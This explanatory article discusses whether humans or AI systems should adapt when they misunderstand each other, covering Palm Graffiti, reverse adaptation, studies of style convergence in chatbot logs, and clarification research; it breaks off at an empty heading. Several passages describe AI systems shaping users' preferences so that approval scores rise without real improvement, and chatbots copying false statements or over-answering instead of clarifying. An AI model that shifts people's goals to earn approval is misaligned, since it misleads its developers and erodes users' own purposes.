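# Who should adapt to whom when humans and AI systems misunderstand each other

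## Two views of alignment, one-way and mutual

When a person and an AI system misunderstand each other, either can adapt to the other, or both can adapt. Most research on AI alignment, which aims to make an AI system's behaviour match what people intend or value, has focused on changing the system. More recently, some researchers have argued that people should adapt too, and that alignment research should help them do so. Two handheld computers from the 1990s provide a simple example of this choice.

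Apple built the Newton to convert its owner's ordinary handwriting into typed text. The early models did this badly enough to become a joke. *Typing Without a Keyboard*, a chapter of O'Reilly's PalmPilot guide, recalls a Doonesbury cartoon in which a man writes "Does this work?" and the Newton's screen shows "Egg freckles?" Palm's designers decided that handwriting varied too much for a small computer to read, so they asked owners to change how they wrote. Their software, Graffiti, accepted a fixed pen stroke for each letter, a simplified version of the normal letter. Route Fifty's *Do palmtops' text input systems see characters or handwriting?* (1999) explains that the stroke for A is an upside-down V.

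The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry *Simplified alphabet for "Palm Graffiti"* describes the product as a gamble that users would learn a new way to write in return for accuracy, and gives a speed of 40 words a minute for experts. In its launch announcement, on the site of the trade journal Pen-Based Computing, Palm promised most users more than 30 words a minute with no errors, though that figure comes from the seller. The announcement also listed the Newton among the machines that could run Graffiti, so Newton owners could either keep their own handwriting and put up with errors, or learn the new strokes and avoid most of the mistakes.

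The Graffiti user adapted by changing a skill. People can also adapt in other ways, some of which are much more of a burden than others. The examples in this table are invented.

| What changes in the person | With a handheld computer | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Writing "mtg 3pm" because long words take too many strokes | Rephrasing a request until the answer improves |
| Skill | Learning the strokes | Learning what a good prompt (the written request) has to contain |
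| Reported judgements | Rating the text "accurate" after getting used to errors | Picking the answer that a rating guide describes as better |
| Habits | Making the simplified letters on paper as well | Using the same clipped style with colleagues |
| Goals | Giving up a diary because long entries are slow | Coming to want the kind of essay that a chatbot writes easily |

A person who changes their wording or learns a new skill still wants the same note or answer, but gets it in a different way. A habit is a way of doing things that continues after the occasion for it has passed. Changes in reported judgements also change developers' measurements, because developers use those judgements to find out what people want. A change in goals is the most far-reaching, since the person would use the goal to decide whether the machine had worked.

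### What alignment asks a system to match

"What people intend or value" covers several targets. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, lists six, drawing largely on the philosopher Iason Gabriel. A system can do what a person instructs, what the person intends, what their behaviour shows they prefer, what they would want if rational and informed, what is objectively in their interest, or what is morally right by the standards of individuals or society. Shen and colleagues choose the last, values, and say that these should be plural because groups disagree.

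When a person adapts, the effect differs across the targets on this list. If users learn to phrase their instructions better, nobody is worse off. But Shen and colleagues include "adaptiveness" among the known weaknesses of preferences as a target, because people come to prefer what they are used to, which makes their preferences an unreliable guide to what they want or deserve. A developer who measures success by preference alone could count a system as well aligned when its users have merely lowered their expectations.

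Developers nevertheless most often collect preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to train large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, to behave in ways that people rate or choose as better. In a common version, people see two answers to the same request and pick one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* so that the scores predict people's picks. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. The formula is a preference model, an assumption built into the algorithm about how a person's goals produce the choices they report.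 Some researchers have tried training people to make choices that fit this assumption.

RLHF is designed to change only the system. Raters supply the standard, and the chatbot adjusts to it. But the score measures approval, which can rise because the answers improve or because the people giving it change. A developer can't tell which has happened from the score alone.

### The argument for changing only the system

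In the one-way view of alignment, only the AI system should change when it and its user do not match. Accounts of this view usually start with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*. Wiener discussed machines that learn, such as a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who had written it. He compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In one, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt over unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

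Wiener concluded that people need to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. He was writing about a machine that people cannot interrupt effectively, because it acts so fast and so irrevocably that they lack the information to step in before it has finished. Later quotations often shorten this condition. An ordinary chatbot exchange does not meet it, since a user who gets a poor answer can ask again. A system that works unattended for hours comes closer to meeting it.

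The argument for one-way fitting holds even without the condition. It is roughly that people build or use a system for some purpose, and the system should be judged by how well it serves that purpose. When its behaviour falls short, changing either the behaviour or the purpose would close the gap, but changing the purpose would not give people what they asked for. For example, a factory owner who was persuaded to want a warehouse full of bottles would no longer have a complaint but would still be bankrupt.

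Another argument is practical. A company can fix a fault in its system once for everybody. If it doesn't, every user has to learn to work around the fault, and those whose speech or writing differs most from what the designers expected have the most to learn. Leaving this work to users also saves the company money, so it has a reason to describe its own shortcomings as users' lack of skill.

This is a strong argument against systems that distort people's purposes, but it gives very little reason to object to a person learning a new stroke or a clearer way to ask, because such learning doesn't change the person's purpose. Wiener himself wrote that human understanding of machines should advance in step with the machines' performance, and that the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who cannot tell when to stop it. He also traced failure to incomplete communication between two "agencies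 essentially foreign to each other", and either side can improve communication. Even the best argument for the strict rule that only the system may change therefore does not fully support it.

People's purposes are also less settled than the argument assumes. Someone who asks for help with a speech may not know what they want to say until they read a draft, and they are not wronged if the draft changes their mind. A defender of one-way alignment can accept this and object only to changes that the person would reject if they learned what caused them. This standard is reasonable but hard to apply, because people seldom know how their tastes formed.

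### The proposal to align people with AI

The two-way view starts from the observation that people change anyway. In co-adaptation, person and system each change in response to the other. The most developed proposal for building alignment around this process is *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the 2024 review presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Shen and colleagues want researchers to state explicitly what they mean by alignment, and to define it as something that runs in both directions and changes over time.

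The proposal is based on a systematic review of papers on machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction. According to the 2024 version, Shen and colleagues narrowed 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024 to 411, which a team of 13 researchers coded by topic. They found that alignment research mostly treats alignment as static and one-directional, and largely omits long-term interaction.

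Their framework has two halves. The first, "aligning AI to humans", is the familiar practice of using people's specifications to train, steer and customise a system. The 2024 version called the second half "aligning humans to AI" and defined it as the study of how people adapt to AI in thought and behaviour, in support of "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to AI advancements". The 2025 version calls it "aligning humans with AI" and includes support for cognitive, behavioural and societal adaptation to fast-moving technology. Both versions describe people adapting to AI, although "with" sounds more equal than "to".

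The 2024 text describes this human half in the most detail. Understanding includes basic AI literacy, training courses, and explanations that help people make sense of an output. Critique includes deciding how far to rely on a system, noticing bias, and auditing systems already in use. Collaboration includes writing better prompts, handing over tasks, and learning from AI tutors. Adaptation in the wider sense includes changes to work, education and social norms, as well as society's responses to those changes, such as regulation.

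The case for studying mutual alignment rests largely on two earlier findings. Explanations that AI developers and researchers had thought effective did not help people find a system's errors in realistic use, and writing with AI assistance changed how people saw their writing, how they went about it and how well they did. Shen and colleagues conclude that many problems appear only in use, and that using a system changes the people whose values it should follow. Both points are sound, and they are reasons to reject any method that collects people's preferences once and treats them as fixed. But evidence that people change around AI does not establish which changes anyone should encourage, and a review that sorts papers by topic cannot establish that either.

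Defenders of one-way alignment could accept much of the human half, because it strengthens people's ability to judge AI systems. Auditing a deployed system, or passing a law about it, holds the system accountable to people. In the category titled "Re-Calibrating Cognition to Align with AI", users correct their picture of how a system works and match their trust to its record, which is milder than the title suggests. The paper's main near-term recommendation on the human side is to design interfaces that draw out people's values more fully, which is a change to the machine. Its long-term recommendation is to equip people to spot and stop risky strategies in an AI system.

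The heading "Adapting to AI advancements" could describe an office that trains its staff to check a chatbot's figures, or one that stops asking for the kinds of report the chatbot writes poorly. These are quite different adaptations, but the framework puts both in the same half.

*Co-Alignment* (2025) takes the two-way idea further by proposing that humans and AI change each other's ways of working during a task, instead of the AI simply conforming to human preferences. It reports a 46 percent improvement in what it calls synergy and a 23 percent gain in robustness under unfamiliar conditions. Both results come from simulated human partners. A simulated partner has no purposes of its own and gives up nothing by changing, so the figures show that the method can improve a joint score, but not whether people would benefit from it or agree to it. The paper calls for tests with human subjects.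 It also acknowledges that a system that actively shapes human behaviour raises ethical questions, and that a mathematical cap on the amount of change does not settle what the limit should be. Experiments with real people, on a shared robot arm and on AI teammates, give firmer evidence on mutual adaptation.

### Learning how a tool works and accepting its standards

"Aligning humans" can thus mean that people learn how a system works, or that they accept its standards as their own. There are good arguments for learning. A person who knows that a chatbot can invent references will check them, and one who knows what to put in a prompt gets a better answer with less effort. But because this kind of learning helps people get what they already wanted, it doesn't support the second meaning, in which people give up what they wanted.

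The political theorist Langdon Winner described the other meaning in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He calls it reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means", and distinguishes it from the ordinary way in which workers adjust to the pace and discipline of an organisation. He is more concerned about people who apply norms from technical processes, such as speed and efficiency, to the rest of their lives. His example is the fashion for speed-reading courses, which measure reading in words per minute and have no place for reading slowly enough to think. People who take such a course learn a skill, but they may also come to treat speed as the standard for good reading.

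One way to tell whether people have adapted their means or their goals is to ask whether they would drop the adaptation if a better machine made it unnecessary. Most Graffiti users would presumably have gone back to their own handwriting once a handheld could read it reliably. Someone who has come to judge essays by how closely they resemble a chatbot's would keep doing so even after a more flexible chatbot arrived, because they would no longer see that standard as an adaptation.

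In practice the two are harder to keep apart. Winner thought that people who work under technical norms all day tend to carry them home. He did not call this inevitable, but he found it hard to see how it could be otherwise in the long run. His evidence is mostly illustration and social theory, so the claim needs testing case by case. If he is right, learning a system's ways can lead people to accept its standards, even though a reason to do the first is not a reason to do the second. One would expect to see this in people's habits, so a habit that continues after the situation that prompted it has ended deserves more attention than its small inconvenience suggests.

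Other people meet a system's standards without having chosen to learn them. *Normativity and Productivism* (2026), a critical analysis of AI sign-language tools, describes deaf people who communicate through such tools when no human interpreter is present. Two people talking normally adjust to each other, but a deaf person using one of these tools has to produce signing that the software can recognise. According to the paper, one result is a change in the formality of the language. This claim is an argument from the philosophy of technology, not a measurement of how signing changes. If it is right, the deaf person loses something the Palm owner does not, because an A written without its crossbar still appears as an A in the finished note, while a change in formality alters part of what the signer expresses.

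### Surroundings that suit the machine

People can also adapt to machines by changing the world around the machine instead of themselves. The philosopher Luciano Floridi warned about this more than a decade before the two-way proposal. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi (2013) gives the example of a dishwasher, whose envelope is a closed box arranged so that a simple machine can do the job. Factories long ago did the same for industrial robots on a larger scale. Floridi writes in the Financial Times article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* that we build artificial environments around robots that make cars, rather than sending them out into the world to do it.

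Floridi claims that enveloping has spread beyond the factory. More sensors, tags, connected devices and machine-readable records turn ordinary surroundings into places where software can act. He calls this a great opportunity, but asks whether technologies will empower people or "force us to adjust to them" because that is the best way, or the only way, to make things work. The second possibility is easy to miss because nobody has to decide on it. Each adjustment is sensible by itself, but together they make the machine's way of doing things the only practical one. In a later talk, reported by the Social Trends Institute, he gave the example of special lanes for robots on city streets.

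Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, held that smart technologies succeed largely because people have enveloped the world for them, and that the machines themselves have no intelligence. Part of this account is now out of date. It explains a warehouse robot much better than it explains current language models, which accept ordinary sentences that nobody has prepared for them. Better machines need less of an envelope, but the warning about adjustment does not depend on the machines being unintelligent. A capable system can still work better with certain formats and phrasings, and people may adapt to these because doing so gets better results.

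Engineers tend to see enveloping more favourably. *Towards Robotic Things in Society* (2019) calls it "terraforming" for robots and points out that it lets them do things they otherwise could not. Beacons inside a shopping mall, for instance, let a drone work out exactly where it is. Asking people to adapt can be defended in a similar way, since every useful tool, including the keyboard, takes some learning. *Pen-Based Computing* made this comparison when Graffiti was new, saying that the software, like a keyboard, moved some of the burden from computer to user, and that accuracy required a new skill similar to shorthand. The O'Reilly guide records the opposing complaint, "isn't technology supposed to serve us?"

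The reply is right about Graffiti, and that is enough to reject one-way fitting as a strict rule. Buyers could see what they would have to learn before paying, and they were the ones who could then take notes faster. Anyone who didn't want to learn it could buy something else or use a paper notebook. The reply is unconvincing when those conditions don't hold. A pedestrian who gives up part of the street to delivery robots may never order a delivery. A deaf person whose hospital has replaced its interpreter with software cannot go back to the interpreter, and telling them that all tools take some learning does not answer their complaint.

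## Who changes their writing style in chatbot conversations

Chatbots accept ordinary sentences, but people may still write to them differently because they are machines. The chatbot's writing may also become more like the user's. In linguistics, convergence is when one speaker's language becomes more like the other's during a conversation. A register is a style that people choose for a kind of listener, such as the simple sentences adults use with small children or the keywords they type into a search engine. Recent studies of chat logs have measured both convergence and register, and they at first seem to disagree about whether people write to a chatbot as they would to another person.

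### Convergence from one message to the next

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured how far users and ChatGPT each move towards the other's writing style in real conversations. The data come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that users agreed to share. Blevins took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages (English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish), each with two to ten pairs of messages.

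A simple similarity score would give both speakers the same number and hide which of them had moved. Blevins therefore used a measure that works in one direction at a time. For a speaker B who replies to a speaker A, and a feature of language t such as negation, it is:

Conv(B to A, t) = P(B uses t, given that A just did) − P(B uses t)

The first term is how often B's replies contain the feature when A's last message contained it, and the second is how often B's replies contain it overall. Suppose a user writes a negation, such as "not" or "never", in 30 percent of all replies, but in 38 percent of replies to messages where the model used one. The user's score is 0.38 − 0.30 = 0.08. A score of zero means A's usage makes no difference to B, and a negative score means B uses the feature less often after A uses it. Without the subtraction, someone who constantly uses negations would appear to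 be copying any partner who used one.

Blevins applied the measure to nine classes of function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which people use mostly without thinking. A second score covers the 100 most frequent nouns in each set of conversations, limited where possible to nouns with a synonym, so that the writer had a choice of words. The baselines were two collections of English conversations between people, one of everyday exchanges (DailyDialog) and one from a technical support channel for the Ubuntu operating system.

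| Who is replying (English) | Function words | Nouns | Negation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 | 0.213 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.036 | 0.132 | −0.005 |
| People in the Ubuntu channel | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 | 0.011–0.012 |

ChatGPT adapted to its users' function words about twice as much as they adapted to its own, and three times as much for nouns. Users adapted to ChatGPT much as people adapt to each other, except on negation. People in the baselines hardly copied each other's negations, but users did copy ChatGPT's, and Blevins suggests that they picked this up from the chatbot's heavy mirroring. ChatGPT adapted more than its users in all eight languages, with average function-word scores from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, compared with 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian for users.

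A shared subject can raise the noun score even when neither side has changed its style, because a good answer to a question about a file has to mention the file. Ubuntu helpers also answered questions about files but scored only 0.103, which suggests that the subject is not the whole explanation. However, the Ubuntu conversations contain about a tenth as much text as the ChatGPT ones, and a short reply has less room to repeat anything.

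Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) largely avoid this problem in an earlier study, *Do language models accommodate their users?* They gave 16 openly available models conversations between people, taken from DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews, and had each model write one speaker's later turns. This let them compare the model's reply with the person's own turn at the same point, on the same subject. In 79 percent of their comparisons, the model's reply had significantly fewer new words than the human one, and in about 62 percent it matched the length of the previous message more closely. The pattern was weaker in the radio interviews, where models often reused fewer of the other speaker's words than the human guests and hosts did.

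Blevins and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions mostly converged less than models trained only to predict text, and that larger models converged slightly less than smaller ones. The ChatGPT figures come from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, two old models from a single company, so newer chatbots may well mirror their users less. Because both baselines are in English, the finding that users treat ChatGPT like a person is secure only for English. Even there, the finding is less certain because English learners wrote the DailyDialog conversations as examples of daily talk, rather than chatting freely.

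### Drift over a whole conversation

Blevins found no consistent change in convergence as conversations went on. Of 32 trends (eight languages, two speakers, two kinds of word), ten were statistically significant, some rising and others falling. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, got a different result from 1,319 longer English conversations in the same collection, all with GPT-4o.

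They compared each user message with the chatbot reply just before it, and then with a random chatbot reply from someone else's conversation. If the message is more like the first than the second, the two sides share something specific to their conversation. They ran the same comparison for the chatbot's replies. Similarity here means how closely two texts match in their rates of ten classes of function words. The gap was 0.068 for the model and 0.037 for users. (These numbers look like Blevins's, but the scales are different and the resemblance is a coincidence.)

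GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply, where the gap was 0.171, and then stayed level. Users started lower and moved closer by about 0.004 per turn. Only "I" words and "you" words accounted for the users' drift. It was twice as strong in open-ended chats, such as role-play and brainstorming, and absent when people asked for help with code.

Part of the drift may have little to do with chatbots. Chen and colleagues also examined 500 telephone conversations between strangers and found that those speakers, too, said "I" less as they went on. When both speakers do this, neither gets closer to the other. But GPT-4o uses few "I" words throughout, so a user who says "I" less over time sounds more like it, even without adapting to it. The effect is also small, and similarity rose in only 50.2 percent of individual conversations.

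The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Blevins tested whether users respond more strongly to the latest message at turn eight than at turn two. Chen and colleagues tested whether the two sides are more alike by turn eight. As Blevins points out, someone who shifts towards a partner's style by the same amount every turn shows no trend on the first test and a clear one on the second.

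Results from Chinese users give another reason to consider similarity in meaning and style separately. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference abstract from August 2026, covers 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong. Meaning converged in about 77 percent of them, but style diverged in about 57 percent. As in the ChatGPT data, the AI did most of the adapting.

### The register people use with chatbots

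In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) found that customers write less politely and less grammatically to a chatbot than to a person, at least when they open a conversation. Zhang and Yu, who work at Amazon, compared customers' messages to human service agents with customers' messages to a chatbot. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5 percent higher for politeness, 5.3 percent higher for grammar and 1.4 percent higher for variety of vocabulary. Informativeness, clarity and strength of emotion did not differ significantly. To illustrate the terse style, Zhang and Yu rewrite a polite request for help with a trip as "paris next month. flights hotels?"

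The size of the difference is hard to judge. Zhang and Yu used a model to measure politeness, and a human reader might have judged it differently. Because the data are private, they report only relative differences, so outsiders can't tell whether 14.5 percent is the gap between courteous and curt messages or between two mildly formal styles. Customers who reached a person may also have had different problems from those who dealt with the chatbot.

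More recent figures support this. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, classifies the user's tone as blunt in 81.5 percent of them and polite in 5.6 percent. Blunt means terse commands without softening or acknowledgement of what the AI produced. The study's "neutral" messages (11.6 percent) also lack conventional politeness, so the exact split between blunt and neutral means little. People also send blunt messages to colleagues, so these percentages alone cannot show that users are blunt because they are writing to a machine.

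Writing tersely saves the user effort, but it can cause trouble for a system that has learned from politer text. Zhang and Yu tested this on a task in which a model reads a customer's first message and picks what the customer wants from a fixed list. They trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. Then they tried to close the gap in style from each side:

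| What Zhang and Yu changed | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained the model on terse rewrites only | −2.6% |
| Trained the model on polished rewrites only | −1.8% |
| Trained the model on the originals and both kinds of rewrite | +2.9% |
| Rewrote customers' messages in the style used with human agents | −1.9% |

Training the model on several styles improved its performance, while rewriting customers' messages made it worse. Zhang and Yu think that rewriting loses small cues to what the customer meant, a risk that also arises when software rewrites prompts for an image generator. Some of the gain from mixed training may come from the size of the training set, which combined all three sets of messages and so was about three times as large. The result still supports the practical case for changing the system instead of its users.

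Register can also affect the replies users get. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) studied 30 people who cooked with help from a chat assistant secretly operated by a human. Sixteen were grouped as "hyper-efficient" because they mostly typed things like "next" and rarely thanked the assistant. Seven were polite and engaged, six asked many questions and were moderately polite, and one was so courteous that they were placed in a separate group.

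Elsweiler and colleagues then simulated 18,000 conversations in which one language model played a user in each style and another played the assistant. Replies to the question-asking style were up to 90 percent longer than replies to the hyper-efficient one and contained up to 38 percent more pieces of information, though they were less dense. Some of that extra information presumably just answers the extra questions, and a cook with wet hands who types "next" probably wants the short version. But the difference is a disadvantage for someone who writes briefly out of habit and doesn't know that a fuller message would have brought a fuller answer. Elsweiler and colleagues see this as a fairness issue, because politeness norms differ between groups and a system may serve some styles better than others.

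### How people can use a machine register and still converge

Users can write more bluntly to chatbots than to people and still converge on them normally, because Blevins's convergence formula subtracts each person's own average and so can't detect a shift in that average. Suppose someone says "thanks" in 40 percent of messages to people, and in 44 percent of those that follow a thank-you. With a chatbot, the same person's figures are 10 and 14 percent. The convergence score is 0.04 in both cases, although the person is four times as likely to thank a human.

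Wu and Cai (2026) help to explain the combination in *A model of rational interlocutors*. They propose that speakers choose the wording from which a particular partner is most likely to recover the message, and weigh that against the effort of producing it. The choice therefore depends on what the speaker believes about the partner. In older experiments that they review, people reused a computer's words more when its start-up screen presented it as a basic system than as an advanced one, although both versions behaved identically. If people were helping a partner they thought limited, they have less reason to do so for a fluent chatbot, and Wu and Cai cite Blevins's result as a sign that the old effect is fading.

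The terse register also fits this theory. People usually give more help to a listener who struggles to understand, with fuller descriptions and clearer speech, but a customer who drops the grammar does the opposite. This suggests that the customer trusts the chatbot to get the point and doesn't think it has feelings to protect. Zhang and Yu guess that customers see chatbots as less socially sensitive or less able to interpret nuance. Less social sensitivity explains the missing courtesies well, but a customer who doubted the chatbot's ability to interpret nuance would probably write more carefully.

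Some evidence suggests that the style people use with machines weakens once the chatbot has replied. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) analysed about 295,000 English conversations from a free chatbot site in 2023. From the first message to the second, users said "please" and "you" more often, and their messages became shorter and simpler. Use of "please" then fell, while thanks kept rising until the fourth message. Schneider and colleagues conjecture that people begin by writing as they would to a machine, then switch to writing as they would to a person after reading a reply that sounds human.

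They are right to call it a conjecture, because there are simpler explanations. Users can't thank a chatbot for an answer before receiving one, and a follow-up can be short because the first message has already given the background. Still, one result in Chen and colleagues' analysis fits an early switch. When they left out the first point of comparison, the user's second message, the users' drift halved to 0.002 per turn and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to having less data, but the same result would also appear if much of the change happened early.

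### Experiments that vary the partner

Chat logs can't separate the effect of a chatbot's behaviour from the effect of knowing that it is a chatbot. *Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025) separated the two with a word game. In each round, two players each write a word and then see both words at the same time. They try to arrive at the same word in as few rounds as possible without repeating any. In one game, a person began with "sunshine" and GPT-4o with "cellar", and in the seventh round both wrote "door". Twenty people played 16 games each, some with another person and some with GPT-4o, and the experimenters sometimes lied about which kind of partner they had.

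Successful games took an average of 8.4 rounds with GPT-4o and 6.4 with a human. Success rates were similar, at 72 percent with GPT-4o and 78 percent with a human. People chose words less closely related to their partner's previous word when playing with GPT-4o than when playing with a human. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that players noticed the model choosing words closer to theirs and so adapted less themselves. Whether the screen described the partner as a person or as an AI made no significant difference.

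This evidence is modest, since there were 20 players and the model's favourite words may differ from a British adult's. But it raises the possibility, which the chat logs could not, that when one partner adapts a great deal, the other adapts less and the pair is slower as a result. The label had no effect, but that doesn't count against the idea that people use a distinct register with machines, since players in a game of single words have no occasion to say "please".

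In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 312 people to a friendly or a direct version of the same GPT-4.1 chatbot, which guided them across a map to an embassy. Another 158 people followed written steps with no chatbot. Users of the friendly version did not write longer or warmer messages, as would be expected if they had taken on the chatbot's general style. A measure of overall style also showed no shift towards the chatbot's style.

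Users whose chatbot used more numbers, personal pronouns or past-tense verbs tended to use more of them too, and 15 of the 37 word classes tested showed a reliable link. These are correlations, so the chatbot may have been following the user as much as the reverse. The broader finding, that users did not adopt the chatbot's tone in a short practical task, is firmer because it comes from random assignment.

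Tone did affect how people rated the conversation, with the friendly chatbot scoring about six points higher on a scale from 19 to 133. Of the people who used the friendly version, 76 percent found the embassy, compared with 62 percent of those who used the direct one. Tone may not explain that gap, because the friendly version also remarked on landmarks and repeated directions when people seemed confused. People given plain written steps did best. Those who used chatbots most often in daily life were more satisfied with this one but less likely to find the embassy, which is another reason not to treat users' approval as proof that a system has helped them. Derner and colleagues did not test whether any change in style lasted beyond the task, so their study leaves open whether chatbots alter how people speak and write elsewhere.

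### Whether mirroring shows understanding

Between people, similar use of function words predicts whether a relationship will begin and how well a group holds together, according to research that Chen and colleagues review. But there is good evidence that chatbots repeat their users' words for a much simpler reason than having understood what the users want.

*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports experiments on GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Each model gave a higher probability to any token (a word or piece of a word) that had already appeared in its prompt. This held even when the experimenters filled the prompt with random words, so that there was nothing to understand. The effect was even stronger for false statements, such as one that bananas are green on the inside.

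Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency for whole sentences, including false ones, across 26 models, though it was weaker in larger models. They traced it to 2 to 4 percent of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Switching those heads off reduced the repetition without hurting the models' performance, so at least some copying is unnecessary for a model to do its task well. Liu and Chu did not test style in conversation, so it remains an inference that the same mechanism contributes to ChatGPT's high scores. That inference is consistent with Blevins and colleagues' earlier study, in which models trained only to predict text generally converged more than instruction-trained ones.

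A chatbot's reply can score well on convergence even when it misreads the user. For example, if a user writes that the invoice won't print but the report is fine, the chatbot might give advice for a report that won't print. That reply repeats the user's noun and negation but addresses the wrong document. A reply can also be correct but score poorly, as when a chatbot answers a blunt, misspelt request in polished prose.

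An AI can match a user's words without doing an equal share of the work in the conversation. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) compares human-AI conversations with conversations between two people. The AI supplied more of the emotional warmth, while users did far more to structure the exchange. Pairs of people split that work almost evenly.

Zhang and Yu's sorting task tests understanding better than any measure of style does. The model had to identify what the customer wanted by choosing a label from a fixed list, so its answer couldn't copy a writing style. Most requests to a chatbot don't come with a list of right answers, however, and when a request could mean several things, the chatbot has to guess or ask.

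## Who asks for clarification when a request is unclear

Grounding is how two parties check that they understand each other, such as by asking "which one?" or saying "I see". The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who helped develop the idea, held that people do this only until they understand each other well enough for their purpose. A repair is a turn in a conversation that corrects a misunderstanding, as in "no, the other Sam". Picking up a user's style is neither grounding nor repair, because a chatbot can do it without checking what the user meant or correcting a misunderstanding.

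### Three ways to handle one unclear request

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for the company's first-quarter sales. The manager means April to June, because the company's financial year starts in April, but the chatbot could equally take the request to mean January to March.

| What happens | Messages | What is still wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot guesses January to March and the manager doesn't notice | 2 | The manager uses the wrong figure |
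| The chatbot asks which quarter, and the manager replies | 4 | Nothing |
| The chatbot guesses January to March, and the manager notices and rephrases | 4 | Nothing |

A lucky guess would settle the request in two messages. Correcting a wrong guess takes as many messages as asking first, but it depends on the manager spotting the mistake. That may be difficult, because a sales figure for the wrong quarter looks like any other sales figure.

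In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had rephrased a question after seeing an answer. In 176, the final version added information, most often a limit such as a period or place. When Wen and colleagues removed such details from test questions, the agents' reports met the original need less well. But for the two agents whose citations they could check, the cited sources supported the claims about as often as before, so a user would not have noticed the problem by checking the references.

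### What chat logs show about who asks

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, measured how much of this work each side does. They used two sets of conversations between people and language models, WildChat and logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat, and a third set, MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. The language model GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn by type, such as clarification, follow-up or repair. Three of the researchers labelled 30 conversations by hand to check the model's labels.

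Users clarified something in 6 percent of their turns, and models did so in 2 percent of theirs. Users were about sixteen times as likely as models to make follow-up requests, such as asking for a longer story. The labels are less reliable for clarifications than for most other kinds of turn, and the hand-labelled sample contained only seven clarifications.

Both ratios compare users with models, which have different roles in the conversation. Someone who wants a story has more reason to request changes than whoever is writing it. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ are a fairer comparison, and they also clarified in only 2 percent of their turns. Their tasks were different, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that direct comparisons are difficult. Still, the low rate alone does not show that models ask too little.

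The repairs users had to make afterwards are better evidence. Users made them in 18 percent of their turns with language models, compared with 3 percent when a person played the assistant. Models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for human assistants. A long answer can cover several meanings of a request, but the user then has to find the relevant part.

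In WildChat, users were more likely to correct or restate something straight after an earlier correction (30 percent) than at the start of a conversation (12 percent). The difficulty of some requests may explain part of this increase. Even so, the manager who rephrases may need more than four messages.

### The RIFTS benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues then built RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat, to test whether models ask for clarification when they should. To choose the messages, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict what a user will do after the reply, without seeing the reply itself. The user might ask for more, question or correct the answer, or do none of these. This is hard to predict from the opening message alone, and the model scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They therefore kept messages for which its prediction was correct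 and most confident.

A model passes if it asks a follow-up question where the user would otherwise have asked for more, and a clarifying question where the user would otherwise have had to question or correct the answer. For example, "I need to remove a heart" calls for clarification because it could be about a photo, a game or an operation. For about a quarter of the messages, the model should answer without asking anything.

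Seven existing models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 percent, while choosing at random among the three kinds of response would score 33 percent. The models were right on 96 percent of the messages that needed no question and on about 2 percent of the rest. They did no better than a program that never asked anything, which would score 24 percent on the test set.

Shaikh and colleagues also used the forecaster to improve Llama 3.1 8B. When the forecaster predicted that the user would ask for more or run into trouble, they added an instruction to ask a follow-up or clarifying question. This raised the model's score on RIFTS to 54 percent. The method had an advantage because a forecaster of the same kind had chosen the test messages. RIFTS also doesn't measure whether a question is useful, and some of its messages hardly need one. For example, it counts a clarifying question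 as the right reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", although a list of common causes would be a reasonable first answer.

### Why training may discourage questions

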